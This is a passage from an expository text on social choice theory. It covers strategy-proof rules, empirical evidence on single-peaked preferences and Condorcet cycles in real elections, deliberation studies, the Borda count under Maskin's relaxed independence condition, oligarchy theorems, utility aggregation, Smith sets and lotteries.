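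- By the same reasoning, L wins if the first person submits LMR and the second submits RLM.
- Now let the true rankings be LRM and RLM. The first person can get L by submitting LMR, and the second can get R by submitting RML. Each would have their favourite, but only one site can win, so at least one of them has a reason to lie.

The result holds for any number of people and sites. If a strategy-proof rule for all single-dipped preferences always chooses a site when it is everyone's favourite, the rule only ever chooses one end or the other. If it also treats people equally, it chooses the right end when at least some fixed number of people prefer it, and the left end otherwise.

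Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Khare (2026), in *Strategy-Proof Set-Valued Choice on Single-Dipped Domains*, allow the outcome to be a set of sites. They require every chosen site to be somebody's favourite, so the outcome can only be the left end, the right end or both. The rules that treat people equally now have two quotas. With nine residents and quotas of four and six, the rule chooses only the left end if fewer than four prefer the right, both ends if four or five do, and only the right end if six or more do.

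"Both" is a kind of compromise because everyone ranks it second, but only if the town will use both sites. If "both" is only a shortlist, the town still needs a way to choose between the two sites.

### Several dimensions

When the alternatives differ in several respects, a group can take the median on each dimension separately. For homes at (1, 0), (4, 1) and (1, 3), this put the library at (1, 1). If the three people care only about distance, no one acting alone can gain by reporting a false address.

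Border and Jordan (1981), in *Straightforward Elections, Unanimity, and Phantom Voters*, showed that the strategy-proof rules here are essentially of this kind. They assumed that preferences are *separable*, so that a person's ranking of the levels on one dimension doesn't depend on the levels of the others, and that the rule adopts any ideal point everyone shares. Every strategy-proof rule then splits into separate one-dimensional rules, each of which may have its own phantoms.

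Taking the median on each issue can reward misreporting when preferences are not separable, meaning that what a voter wants on one issue depends on the outcome of another. Suppose three councillors set spending on roads and parks, in millions, by taking the median of each. Their ideal budgets are (3, 3), (5, 1) and (6, 5), so the result is (5, 3). The first councillor also worries about the total, and wants less for parks if roads get more than the councillor's ideal. Let x and y be the amounts by which roads and parks exceed that ideal, and let the councillor's dissatisfaction be x² + y² + xy. If everyone reports honestly, it is 4. If the first councillor instead reports 2 for parks, the result becomes (5, 2) and the dissatisfaction falls to 3.

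The term xy makes these preferences non-separable. Border and Jordan proved that if people's preferences may include even small terms of this kind, the only strategy-proof rules that respect unanimity are dictatorships.

Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti proposed a different condition in 1993. A person must prefer one alternative to another whenever the first lies between the second and their peak on every dimension. This excludes the councillor's preferences, since (5, 3) lies between (5, 2) and (3, 3). *Strategy-proof interval aggregation* (Yu, 2026) applies the condition to groups that choose an interval, such as the start and end of an event. If three people want 10:00 to 17:00, 12:00 to 15:00 and 14:00 to 20:00, the median start and end times give 12:00 to 17:00.

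On a single axis, every placement of the n − 1 phantoms gives an efficient rule. For intervals, Yu proves that with an odd number of people, only the plain median is efficient, strategy-proof and treats people equally. With an even number, no rule has all three properties. For example, two people might agree to take the earlier of their start times and of their end times. If one wants 9:00 to 17:00 and the other 12:00 to 13:00, the event runs from 9:00 to 13:00. But both may prefer 12:00 to 17:00, if the first cares mostly about finishing late and the second about not starting early. Yu credits Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe with showing in 2007 that in more than two dimensions, rules that are both efficient and strategy-proof are almost dictatorial.

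Groups can also manipulate medians in two dimensions, though not on a single axis. If the second and third people choosing the library both report (2, 2) as their address, the medians move from (1, 1) to (2, 2), which is closer to both of their homes. Yu finds that preventing group manipulation for intervals requires either fixing one end of the interval in advance or letting the result depend on only one person's report.

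## How closely real preferences fit, and whether discussion helps

If everyone's ranking fits one axis, majority voting is guaranteed to be consistent and the median rule is guaranteed to be strategy-proof. Large electorates hardly ever meet this condition, yet their majority votes hardly ever form a cycle. A shared axis is only one way to avoid a cycle, so how well rankings fit an axis and how often cycles occur are separate questions, though people often treat them as one.

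### How many voters fit an axis

An exact test of whether preferences are single-peaked needs ballots that rank every candidate, and these are scarce. *Proportionality in Practice* (2025) describes 5,485,379 ballots from 1,070 Scottish council elections. Only 13% rank all the candidates or all but one. Another 14% name a single candidate, so they fit any axis.

Two constituencies in the Irish general election of 2002 provide better data. In *Multi-Dimensional Single-Peaked Consistency and Its Approximations*, Sui, Francois-Nienaber and Boutilier (2013) took the ballots that ranked every candidate and searched for the axis that fitted the most voters, then for a good pair of axes.

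| | Dublin West | Dublin North |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 9 | 12 |
| Complete ballots | 3,800 | 3,662 |
| Voters who fit the best single axis | 109 (2.9%) | 14 (0.4%) |
| Voters who fit the best pair of axes found | 2,498 (65.7%) | 1,732 (47.3%) |

The single-axis figures are tiny but well above chance, since a given axis fits only 0.07% of the possible rankings of nine candidates. Sorting the voters into camps, each with its own axis, would take at least 35 axes in Dublin West and 262 in Dublin North.

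The figures for two axes look much better, but two axes are also far easier to fit than one. They constrain a voter only when one candidate lies between another and the voter's favourite on both axes. Sui and colleagues give an example with five candidates in which only one candidate lies between the same two others on both axes, and 96 of the 120 possible rankings fit. It is hard to say how much structure the 65.7% represents without knowing what share of random rankings would fit the Dublin axes.

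Exactly single-peaked preferences are rare in other collections too. Boehmer and Schaar (2022), in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, report that only 0.03% of a large set of three- and four-candidate contests based on Netflix data were single-peaked. They also cite a study of five-candidate presidential elections at the American Psychological Association, which found no evidence of any such restriction. In their own sample of 6,000 profiles, 1.3% were single-peaked, but the "voters" in that sample were mostly sports results, music charts and statistical indicators. Nearly all the single-peaked profiles came from weekly boxing rankings, which barely change from week to week.

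### How often majorities cycle

If all rankings were equally likely, a large electorate choosing among seven candidates would have no Condorcet winner about 37% of the time. Real elections lack one far less often. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) counted the Condorcet winners in several collections of ranked ballots.

| Ballots | Contests | No Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| American ranked-choice elections, 1998–2024 | 538 | 2 (0.4%) |
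| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 14 (1.3%) |
| Australian state and mayoral elections, 2015–2023 | 328 | 0 |
| Polls on a free website | 22,309 | 5,884 (26%) |

The Scottish elections had seven candidates on average, and random rankings of that many candidates would fail to produce a Condorcet winner far more often than 1.3% of the time. The American total includes 28 American Psychological Association elections, all of which had a Condorcet winner. Researchers found no restricted domain in elections of this kind. *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation* (2023) reports a similar rate, with 13 of 1,171 ranked-ballot elections lacking a Condorcet winner.

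The website's polls are different because they are small. Those with a Condorcet winner had 33 ballots and nine options on average. In a group of that size, two options can easily tie, which can leave a poll without a Condorcet winner even if there is no cycle. Cycles therefore deprived at most 26% of the polls of a winner. Even so, a committee is more likely than a city to end up without a Condorcet winner.

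Both American exceptions were true cycles, and both depended on one close result.

| Election | Majority results |
|---|---|
| Minneapolis city council, Ward 2, 2021 | Arab beat Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15 |
| Oakland school board, District 4, 2022 | Resnick beat Manigo by 557 votes, Hutchinson beat Resnick by 299, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46 |

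About 10,000 people voted in Minneapolis. If eight of those who preferred Worlobah to Arab had reversed the two, Arab would have beaten every other candidate head to head.

Older research found more cycles. A 2014 survey by the political scientist Adrian Van Deemen covered studies of 265 elections, of which 25, or about 9%, had a cycle. This rate is probably too high, because researchers are more likely to write up an election that has a cycle than one that doesn't. Van Deemen thought the data were too poor to settle how much the paradox matters in practice.

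Few countries use ranked ballots in national elections, so most evidence about voters' rankings comes from surveys. The largest study, Barbaro and Kurella's *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (2025), uses post-election surveys from 253 elections in 59 countries. Respondents rated each party or presidential candidate on an 11-point scale, and Barbaro and Kurella turned each person's ratings into a ranking, with ties where two ratings were equal. They found a cycle that prevented a Condorcet winner in one of the 41 presidential elections (Peru, 2011) and in none of the 212 parliamentary elections.

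Because a survey is only a sample, they also drew 10,000 new samples from each survey's respondents and repeated the count. In the Peruvian case, 74% of these samples gave a consistent ranking. When they weighted the original respondents to correct for voter groups that the survey had under-represented, the cycle disappeared. Cycles can also occur among parties that all lose to the Condorcet winner, but of 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates, only five formed a cycle.

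A more common sampling error is a consistent ranking that differs from the electorate's. In 2002, Regenwetter and colleagues called this misrepresentation. In the German survey of 2013, for example, 799 people preferred the Christian Democrats to the Social Democrats and 772 preferred the Social Democrats. The Social Democrats became the Condorcet winner in about a quarter of the new samples, but none contained a cycle.

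Some cycles do appear in national data. Kurrild-Klitgaard (2001), in *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting*, found one in a poll that asked Danes to compare possible prime ministers two at a time. According to Barbaro and Kurella, earlier research points to a likely cycle in only two national elections, the Danish election of 1994 and the American one of 2016. They can't check the American case with their own data, because the American surveys usually asked for ratings of only two candidates.

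### Why a partial fit is usually enough

A result in Niemi's *Majority Decision-Making with Partial Unidimensionality* (1969) explains much of the gap between the two sets of figures. Niemi asked how likely a cycle is when only some people's rankings fit a common axis. He assumed three alternatives, with all six rankings equally likely.

For three people, the chance of a cycle is zero if some axis fits all of them and 25% if none does. No axis fits 48 of the grant panel's 216 profiles, and 12 of those 48 produce a cycle, which is also 25%. The other figures in this table come from counting the profiles for five and seven people in the same way.

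| People | Number who fit the best axis | Chance of a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 (67%) | 25% |
| 5 | 4 (80%) | 11% |
| 7 | 5 (71%) | 19% |
| 7 | 6 (86%) | 4% |

Niemi also found that, for a given share of people who fit, cycles become rarer as the group grows. Once the share is above two-thirds, the chance of a cycle approaches zero.

A simple calculation explains the threshold. Let the axis be a, b, c, and let s be the share of people whose rankings fit it. Suppose these people are spread evenly over the four single-peaked rankings, abc, bac, bca and cba. Three of the four put b above a, while both of the remaining rankings, acb and cab, put a above b. So the share of people who prefer b to a is 3s/4, which is more than half exactly when s is more than two-thirds. The same is true of b against c. If s is 70%, b should win each of these votes with 52.5%. Chance could easily reverse that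 lead in a group of seven, but almost never in an electorate of 100,000.

Feld and Grofman gave a more general explanation that doesn't require an even spread. Two people with opposite rankings, such as abc and cba, cancel each other out in every majority vote. Once all such pairs cancel, at most three different rankings are left, and these alone determine the results. Here is an example with 101 voters.

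| Ranking | Voters | Opposite ranking | Voters | Left after cancelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| abc | 22 | cba | 20 | 2 × abc |
| bca | 21 | acb | 14 | 7 × bca |
| bac | 16 | cab | 8 | 8 × bac |

All six rankings occur, and 22 people rank the middle alternative last. None of the 17 leftover ballots does, so these ballots are single-peaked, and the majority ranking is bac. With three alternatives and no tied votes, a cycle can occur only if the leftover rankings form a Condorcet profile and none of them has more than half of the leftover ballots. With more alternatives, the same test applies to every set of three.

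A small minority can give a large electorate a consistent ranking. If most voters rank the alternatives at random, their ballots nearly cancel out, and the few per cent who share an axis decide the result. Feld and Grofman suggest that the news media could have this effect by describing politics in terms of left and right. The argument fails if several organised minorities each have a different axis, because their rankings need not cancel out.

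A near fit does not rule out a majority cycle, even in a larger group. Suppose that in an electorate of 101, 50 people submit abc, 50 submit bca and one submits cab. All but one of these rankings fit the axis a, b, c, yet a beats b by 51 to 50, b beats c by 100 to 1, and c beats a by 51 to 50.

The Dutch election of 2017 had some of the closest margins in Barbaro and Kurella's data. Respondents placed the centrist party D66 between GroenLinks on the left and the conservative VVD on the right. D66 beat the VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD beat GroenLinks by 376 to 368. A cycle would occur if both results were reversed and D66 still beat GroenLinks. The only ranking without ties that supports both reversals is GroenLinks, VVD, D66. It puts the centrist party last, and only about 5% of respondents held it.

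About 80% of those respondents had single-peaked preferences over the three parties, which is less impressive than it sounds because some axis always fits at least two-thirds of people who rank three alternatives without ties. At least one alternative comes last on no more than a third of the ballots, and an axis with that alternative in the middle fits everyone who doesn't rank it last.

Across all the surveys, people gave lower ratings to parties further from their own position on the left–right scale. But one dimension was seldom enough to account for the ratings. Barbaro and Kurella needed three underlying factors in 49% of the elections and two in another 34%. The instability theorems for several dimensions don't imply that such elections would often lack a winner, because the theorems allow proposals anywhere in the space, while voters in an election choose from a short list of parties.

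### Two peaks and divisive candidates

On some issues, people have a clear axis in mind but their preferences still aren't single-peaked. In 2014, the political scientist Patrick Egan pointed out that people who think current policy is failing to solve a public problem may prefer a change in either direction to no change. Someone who wants much more policing might rank a switch to social programmes second and the existing mixture last. Plotted along the axis, this person's preferences have two peaks, with a valley at the status quo.

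Such preferences cause trouble mainly when only some people have them. If everyone ranks the status quo last, it loses to both alternatives, and a vote between those two settles the ranking. Now suppose a city is choosing between less policing, the current level and more, and its voters fall into three groups.

| Share of voters | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | Less | Current | More |
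| 33% | Current | More | Less |
| 33% | More | Less | Current |

Only the last group's preferences have two peaks, but the results still form a cycle in which less policing beats the current level, the current level beats more policing, and more policing beats less.

Voters' preferences in the French presidential election of 2002 departed from a single peak in another way. Jacques Chirac of the centre-right won 19.9% of the first-round vote, Jean-Marie Le Pen of the far right 16.9%, and the Socialist Lionel Jospin 16.2%. Jospin was eliminated, and Chirac defeated Le Pen in the second round with 82%. Markström and colleagues note that the economists Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin have used this election as an example of preferences that are not single-peaked.

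Le Pen was divisive, so suppose that every voter ranked him either first or last of the three. Some of his supporters would have put Chirac last, and others Jospin. Each of the three would then have come last on somebody's ballot, so no axis could fit all the voters. Majority voting would still have been consistent, because no voter would have ranked Le Pen in the middle, which is a form of value restriction. The survey data also suggest a clear result, though they rate the parties, not the candidates. Barbaro and Kurella find from these ratings that Chirac would have beaten every rival and Le Pen would have lost to every rival.

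### Riker and Mackie on the popular will

The American political scientist William Riker drew a bleak conclusion from Arrow's theorem. In *Liberalism against Populism* (1982), he argued that elections cannot reveal what the people want, for these reasons:

- Different voting rules can choose different winners from the same rankings, and no rule is clearly the right one.
- When there is a cycle, the result depends on who controls the agenda.
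- People may vote strategically, and an observer who sees only the votes cannot tell whether they did.

Riker held that voting can at most let citizens remove officials they dislike, and that it cannot give a government a mandate for a particular policy.

Riker supported the argument with cases from American history. In 1956, the House of Representatives debated a bill to provide federal money for school construction. Adam Clayton Powell, a congressman from New York, proposed an amendment that would deny the money to states with segregated schools. The House adopted the amendment and then rejected the amended bill. Riker believed the House would have passed the original bill. If so, there was a cycle: the amended bill beat the original, the status quo beat the amended bill, and the original would have beaten the status quo. Riker thought some opponents of federal aid had voted for the amendment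 to defeat the whole bill.

The House never held a final vote on the original bill, so the last step of this cycle is Riker's inference about how members would have voted. In *Democracy Defended* (2003), Gerry Mackie went through Riker's main cases and others in the literature, and argued that the claimed cycles came from mistaken or doubtful guesses about people's preferences.

The newer data support Mackie on mass elections, where cycles are too rare to make the idea of a majority will meaningless. They are weaker evidence about legislatures, where politicians can write an amendment to split a majority and only a few alternatives ever reach a vote. Finding no cycle among the parties on a ballot doesn't rule out a cycle among the policies a parliament might consider.

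Riker's point about voting rules has more support. In Barbaro and Kurella's surveys, the Condorcet winner came first in only 61% of the parliamentary elections held under proportional representation and 79% of the presidential elections. In Mexico in 2000, Vicente Fox won the presidency, although the ratings suggest that he would have lost to each of his main rivals one-on-one. The problem also occurs with ranked ballots. Todd and Volić found that in Alaska's special election for Congress in August 2022, the Republican Nick Begich would have beaten each of the other candidates one-on-one. The official count repeatedly eliminated the candidate with the fewest first choices, and Begich was eliminated first.

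Some rules agree more often than this. The Borda count's winner was also the Condorcet winner in 93% of the surveys. Such frequent agreement between two very different rules is evidence against the claim that the winner depends only on which rule is used.

### Whether discussion produces a shared axis

Some political theorists have answered Riker by pointing to what happens before a vote. In 2003, John Dryzek and Christian List argued that discussion can make preferences more nearly single-peaked without making people agree on what is best. They called this agreement "at a meta-level", and it has three parts:

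1. People come to see the choice as being mainly about one thing.
2. They agree on where each alternative lies along that dimension.
3. Each person picks a favourite position and likes alternatives less the further they are from it.

Suppose a town must keep its small hospital, merge it with a larger one nearby, or close it. At first, some residents think about cost, some about travel time and some about the mayor who proposed the merger. Discussion might persuade them all that the choice is about how much to pay for care close to home. They would then see the merger as the middle option, and few would rank it last. Those who want to keep the hospital and those who want to close it would disagree as much as before.

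List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean published the first empirical test of this idea in 2013, in the *Journal of Politics*. They used Deliberative Polls, which Fishkin designed. The organisers survey a random sample of the public and invite the respondents to meet, usually for a weekend. The participants receive balanced briefing material, talk in small groups with a moderator and put questions to experts. They then retake the survey.

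List and colleagues took each issue on which participants had ranked several policies and measured, before and after the event, the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted the same axis. This share generally rose. It rose more on issues that had received little public attention than on prominent ones, and more among participants who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Agreement about the best policy did not generally increase, so growing consensus cannot explain the change. Dryzek and List had predicted this pattern.

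With three policies, the best axis always fits at least two-thirds of the participants, which affects how to read any change in the share that fit. A rise from 70% to 80%, for example, would be a gain of ten points out of a possible 30. By Niemi's argument, even a small rise could matter in a large group that starts close to the threshold. A group that starts well above it is already unlikely to have a cycle, so discussion can do little to reduce that risk further.

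Comparing the same people before and after an event cannot show which part of the event caused a change. Participants may have read the briefing material, followed the news or talked to their families. Cynthia Farrar and colleagues addressed part of this problem with an experiment in a Deliberative Poll in New Haven, Connecticut, reported in 2010. Participants discussed an airport expansion and the sharing of tax revenue between towns. A random half started with the airport and the other half with revenue sharing, so the researchers could compare people who had already discussed an issue with people who had not. Discussion had a much larger effect for revenue sharing, which few people had thought about before, than for the airport, already a well-known local dispute.

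Both studies therefore suggest that discussion helps least on issues people already argue about. The briefing material may also have an effect, which neither study fully separates from that of discussion. If it lists the policies from least change to most, participants may adopt the organisers' ordering as their axis.

Valeria Ottonelli and Daniele Porello (2013) argue that agreement at a meta-level is a great deal to ask of a society whose members hold different values. People would have to agree on what the choice is about, what each policy means in those terms and which other considerations to leave out. In the hospital example, residents who care about the staff's jobs would have to stop giving those jobs separate weight. A group might reach a shared axis because some members' concerns have dropped out of the discussion.

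Soroush Rafiee Rad and Olivier Roy (2021) studied the question with computer simulations in which people revise their rankings after learning those of others. The simulations allowed ties, so the condition that makes majority voting consistent is that preferences are *single-plateaued*, rather than single-peaked in the usual sense. A person with single-plateaued preferences may be indifferent between several neighbouring favourites but likes other alternatives less the further they are from these favourites. In most of the simulations, discussion brought the group closer to this condition.

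But when the simulated people gave great weight to their own opinions, discussion tended to create cycles where there had been none, whether or not the group had come to share an axis. Stubborn participants move only part of the way towards one another, and their final rankings can be harder to combine than their initial ones. These results come from a model, and its assumptions about how people change their minds may not hold in a real meeting.

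## What to do when no restriction holds

A group whose rankings fit none of these restrictions can still compare each pair of options by majority vote, and it will often find no cycle. But if it has to choose a rule before seeing the ballots, it needs a plan in case the majority votes form a cycle. Giving up weak Pareto gains almost nothing, and few groups would accept a dictator. The group can instead give up IIA, relax transitivity, collect more information than rankings, or stop requiring a single definite answer.

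### Letting other alternatives count

Most familiar voting rules violate IIA, and of these the Borda count has the strongest defence. Suppose three people rank the options abc and two rank them bca, and each ranking gives two points to its first choice and one to its second.

| | Three people (abc) | Two people (bca) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| b | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| c | 0 | 2 | 2 |

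So b wins by 7 points to 6, although three of the five people prefer a to b. All five prefer b to c, so c could not have won, but if c withdraws, a wins instead of b.

These rankings are single-peaked on the axis a, b, c, and majority voting gives the consistent ranking abc. But a restriction that makes majority voting consistent may not fix the problems of other rules, and the Borda count violates IIA even on this axis. If the two people submit bac instead, which is also single-peaked, a beats b by 8 points to 7, though nobody has changed their order of a and b.

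Supporters of the Borda count can reply that b is a reasonable winner, because everyone ranks it first or second while two people rank a last. Marginal Revolution's *The Borda Count is the Best Method of Voting* (2025), a post on an economics blog, argues that two-way votes discard so much information that they cannot distinguish rational voters from irrational ones. The three results in the grant panel's cycle, for example, would have been the same if two people had preferred a to b, b to c and c to a, and a third had held the opposite preferences.

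Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, argues that IIA is too strict because it stops a group from considering how strongly people feel. If someone ranks c between a and b, they probably see a bigger difference between a and b than if the two were neighbours. For example, if a person's satisfaction with each of three alternatives is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, the average gap is 1/2 between first and last but 1/4 between neighbours. Maskin therefore lets the group's order of x and y depend only on how each person orders them and how many alternatives each person ranks between them.

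This weaker condition still excludes some spoilers. In Maskin's example, based on the Republican primaries of 2016, voters hold these rankings:

- 40% rank Trump first, Kasich second and Rubio third.
- 35% rank Kasich first, Trump second and Rubio third.
- 25% rank Rubio first, Kasich second and Trump third.

Counting first choices elects Trump, although 60% prefer Kasich to Trump. If Rubio's supporters moved him to the bottom of their ballots, Kasich would win. Nobody ranks Rubio between Kasich and Trump in either case, so Maskin's condition requires those two to finish in the same order both times, and counting first choices violates it.

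Maskin proves that, on the full domain, only the Borda count satisfies this condition along with May's three conditions (extended to more than two alternatives), continuity and a mild consistency requirement. The consistency requirement is that if separate parts of the population all arrive at the same ranking, without ties, its top alternative must also win in the whole population.

The points can be derived from the Condorcet profile, in which a third of the people submit each of the rankings xyz, yzx and zxy. If the group ranked x above y, equal treatment of people and alternatives would force it to rank y above z and z above x, which is a cycle. So the group must declare a tie. Two-thirds of the people rank x one place above y, and one-third rank y two places above x, so a two-place lead must count twice as much as a one-place lead. In the five-person example, b's two leads of two places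 therefore outweigh a's three leads of one place.

Maskin's proof assumes a continuum of voters. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extend the result to finite groups by requiring that a small change in preferences never affects the outcome too much. *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) proves another finite version. For three candidates, however, Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructs rules that meet Maskin's independence condition and other sensible requirements but are far from the Borda count.

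Maskin's condition also allows the addition of c to change the winner in the five-person example. Every ballot ranks c immediately below b, so c could be a weaker candidate from b's own party, nominated to make b win instead of lose. Maskin's inference about strength of feeling assumes that nobody can tell the alternatives apart in advance, and it fails if somebody adds an alternative to widen a gap in the rankings.

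Such reversals also happen when nobody intends them. Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 language models on a world history exam by their average rank for accuracy, time and output length, which is equivalent to the Borda count. Claude 3 Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. When they added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all the others, GPT-3.5 came fourth and Claude 3 Opus fifth. They found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects. They also searched sets of three metrics for majority cycles and found at least one in each of 51 subjects, so neither the Borda count nor majority rule avoids these problems for every choice of models and metrics.

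The Borda count also rewards misreporting, as the council's vote on tax rates showed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Borda reportedly answered this objection by saying that his scheme was intended for honest people. Two medieval advocates of the method, Ramon Lull and Nicholas of Cusa, recommended that voters first swear to tell the truth.

### Relaxing transitivity

Transitivity applies to ties as well as wins. A group could require it only for wins, which would allow a to tie with b, and b with c, while a beats c. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed in 1969 that any such rule that meets Arrow's conditions of unrestricted domain, weak Pareto and IIA is an *oligarchy*. Some set of people gets its way whenever its members agree, and each member has a veto. If any one member ranks x above y, the group cannot rank y above x.

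In *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma*, Gibbard (2014) calls this a "liberum veto oligarchy", after the rule that let any member of the old Polish parliament block a decision. In *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions* (2014), he calls such a system "vastly unsatisfactory".

The proof resembles that of Arrow's theorem. The spreading step uses only wins, so a coalition that is almost decisive for one pair is still decisive for every pair. The shrinking step in Arrow's proof relies on transitive ties, so *Arrovian juntas* replaces it with an argument about overlaps between decisive coalitions. Let G and H be two decisive coalitions, and consider this profile.

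| People | Ranking |
|---|---|
| In both G and H | xyz |
| In G only | zxy |
| In H only | yzx |
| In neither | zyx |

Everyone in the decisive coalition G ranks x above y, and everyone in the decisive coalition H ranks y above z, so the group ranks x above z. Only the people in both coalitions rank x above z, so their overlap is decisive. The overlap can't be empty, because then everyone would rank z above x and the group's ranking would violate weak Pareto.

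In a finite group, the people who belong to every decisive coalition form a decisive coalition themselves, called the oligarchy. The group cannot rank y above x if any member of the oligarchy prefers x. If it could, the people who prefer y would form a decisive coalition without that member, but every decisive coalition includes the whole oligarchy.

An oligarchy with one member is a dictatorship. If the rule treats people equally, everybody belongs to the oligarchy, and the group ranks one alternative above another only when all its members do. On the grant panel, this produces a three-way tie when the rankings are abc, bca and cab. It also produces a three-way tie when they are abc, bca and cba, even though a majority prefers b to each of the others.

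A group could ask for even less and require only that wins never form a cycle. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (2020) sets out Julian Blau and Rajat Deb's 1977 theorem about such rules. They assumed that the rule satisfies IIA, treats alternatives equally, and never harms an alternative for gaining support. If there are five alternatives and the electorate splits into five blocs, at least one bloc has a veto. If the rule also treats people equally, any fifth of the electorate has a veto.

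To see why, suppose no bloc has a veto, meaning the other four can always overrule it. Suppose also that the blocs submit the rankings bcdea, cdeab, deabc, eabcd and abcde. Only the first bloc ranks b above a, so a beats b. Only the second ranks c above b, so b beats c. Likewise, c beats d, d beats e and e beats a, completing a cycle. If there are at least as many alternatives as people, each bloc can be a single person, so somebody has a veto.

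Blair and Pollak (1982) studied cycle-free rules that satisfy only Arrow's conditions of unrestricted domain, IIA and weak Pareto. Under these rules, when there are more alternatives than people, someone can veto the group's decision on many pairs of alternatives. The share of such pairs approaches 100% as the number of alternatives grows. Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, quote Sen's conclusion that arbitrary power "lingers in one form or another even when transitivity is dropped".

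Weakening IIA does not always remove vetoes either. *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (2021) proves that with four or more alternatives, vetoes persist under one weaker version of IIA, even for rules that may leave some pairs unranked.

*Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* recommends a rule called Split Cycle, which relaxes both IIA and transitivity. In every majority cycle, the rule discards the win with the smallest margin. In the 2021 Minneapolis cycle, that was Worlobah's 15-vote win over Arab, so Split Cycle elects Arab. This violates IIA, because Worlobah's win over Arab would have counted if voters had ranked Gordon differently. When all the margins in a cycle are equal, as on the grant panel, Split Cycle discards every win and leaves a tie.

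### Measuring strength of preference

Suppose someone could measure how satisfied each panel member would be with each proposal. These numbers fit the rankings that produced the cycle.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 (abc) | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| Person 2 (bca) | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| Person 3 (cab) | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| Sum | 19 | 20 | 14 |
| Lowest | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Ranking the proposals by total satisfaction gives bac, and ranking them by the satisfaction of the least satisfied person gives abc. Both methods produce transitive rankings, satisfy weak Pareto, and compare two proposals using only people's numbers for those two.

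But if person 3's numbers all double, the sums become 24, 23 and 21, and *a* wins. Doubling them doesn't change person 3's preferences, so the sums are meaningful only if everyone uses the same scale.

Sen proved in 1970 that using utilities instead of rankings does not avoid Arrow's theorem unless we can compare utilities between people, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains. If each person's scale is arbitrary, we can stretch and shift it to turn any two different numbers into any other two in the same order, such as 10 and 8 into 2 and 1. Under IIA, the group can use only the numbers for the two alternatives it is comparing. Since the choice of scale can't affect the result, the group can use only the order of those numbers, so Arrow's theorem still applies.

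Different rules require different comparisons between people. Ranking options by the lowest utility anyone gets from them requires knowing who is worse off. The philosopher John Rawls defended a similar principle for distributing basic goods. Adding utilities, as utilitarians recommend, requires knowing whether one person's gain exceeds another's loss.

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for adding people's utilities. It uses choices between lotteries to measure utility. If someone is indifferent between b for certain and a lottery with an 80% chance of a and a 20% chance of c, then b has utility 0.8 on a scale where a has 1 and c has 0. Harsanyi assumed that each person, and the group, ranks lotteries by expected utility, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone in it is. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individuals'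 utilities. This is because the second assumption makes the group's expected utility depend only on the individuals' expected utilities, and mixing two lotteries mixes all these expected utilities in the same proportions, so the relation between them has to be linear.

Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights, so someone still has to compare different people's utilities. Brandl and Brandt point out that the theorem also applies to one profile at a time, so a person's weight might change when preferences change.

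Maskin adds that attitude to risk differs from strength of preference. A cautious person may refuse the lottery above while a gambler accepts it, even if they like b equally well. It is doubtful whether this difference should affect an election, where the alternatives involve no lottery.

A more practical problem is that people can exaggerate how strongly they prefer one option. We can test whether someone prefers x to y by offering them the choice, but Maskin sees no comparable test for how much they prefer it. If people score two proposals from 0 to 10, someone whose honest scores are 6 and 5 does better to report 10 and 0. If everyone does this, adding the scores gives the same result as a majority vote.

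Scoring each person's best alternative 1 and worst 0 limits exaggeration, but it makes the result between two alternatives depend on a third. On this scale, the panel's totals are about 1.8 for b and 1.5 for a, so b wins. If c withdraws, each member scores one of the two remaining proposals 1 and the other 0, and a wins by 2 to 1.

In *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*, Lehtinen defends comparing utilities between voters and argues that strategic voting is beneficial if we judge voting by the total utility of its outcomes.

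People can also grade each alternative in words such as "good" or "poor", and the group can then rank the alternatives by their median grades. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki have developed and defended a refined version of this method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that median grading satisfies Arrow's conditions, restated for grades. However, this depends on people having a common understanding of the grades. If their thresholds for "good" can differ widely, an impossibility result closely related to Arrow's applies.

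Choosing by median grade can also go against the majority. Suppose three people grade x good, poor and good, respectively, and grade y excellent, fair and terrible. Two of the three prefer y, but x has the higher median.

### Shortlists

A group can also accept that some ballots don't single out a winner and report the Smith set, the smallest set of alternatives that each beat every alternative outside it. To find this set, the group starts with the alternative that wins the most two-way votes. It adds every alternative that beats or ties with that one, then every alternative that beats or ties with any of those, and continues until there is nothing to add.

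If there is a Condorcet winner, the set contains only that winner. In the grant panel's cycle, the set contains all three proposals, so the panel has to choose on other grounds, such as cost.

The set can include an alternative that everyone ranks below another. With the rankings abcd, bcda and cdab, a beats b, b beats c, c beats d and d beats a, so all four are in the set. But everyone prefers c to d, so the group should remove d before choosing.

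### Lotteries

The group can draw the winner at random, with probabilities that depend on the votes, instead of leaving the last step to someone's judgement. The *majority margin* of x over y is the number of people who prefer x minus the number who prefer y. A lottery is *maximal* if the alternative it draws has, on average, a majority margin of at least zero against every alternative, and therefore against every other lottery.

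In the grant panel's cycle, every winning margin is one vote. Let the lottery choose a, b and c with probabilities p, q and r.

- Against a, the draw wins if it is c and loses if it is b, so r must be at least q.
- Against b, it wins if it is a and loses if it is c, so p must be at least r.
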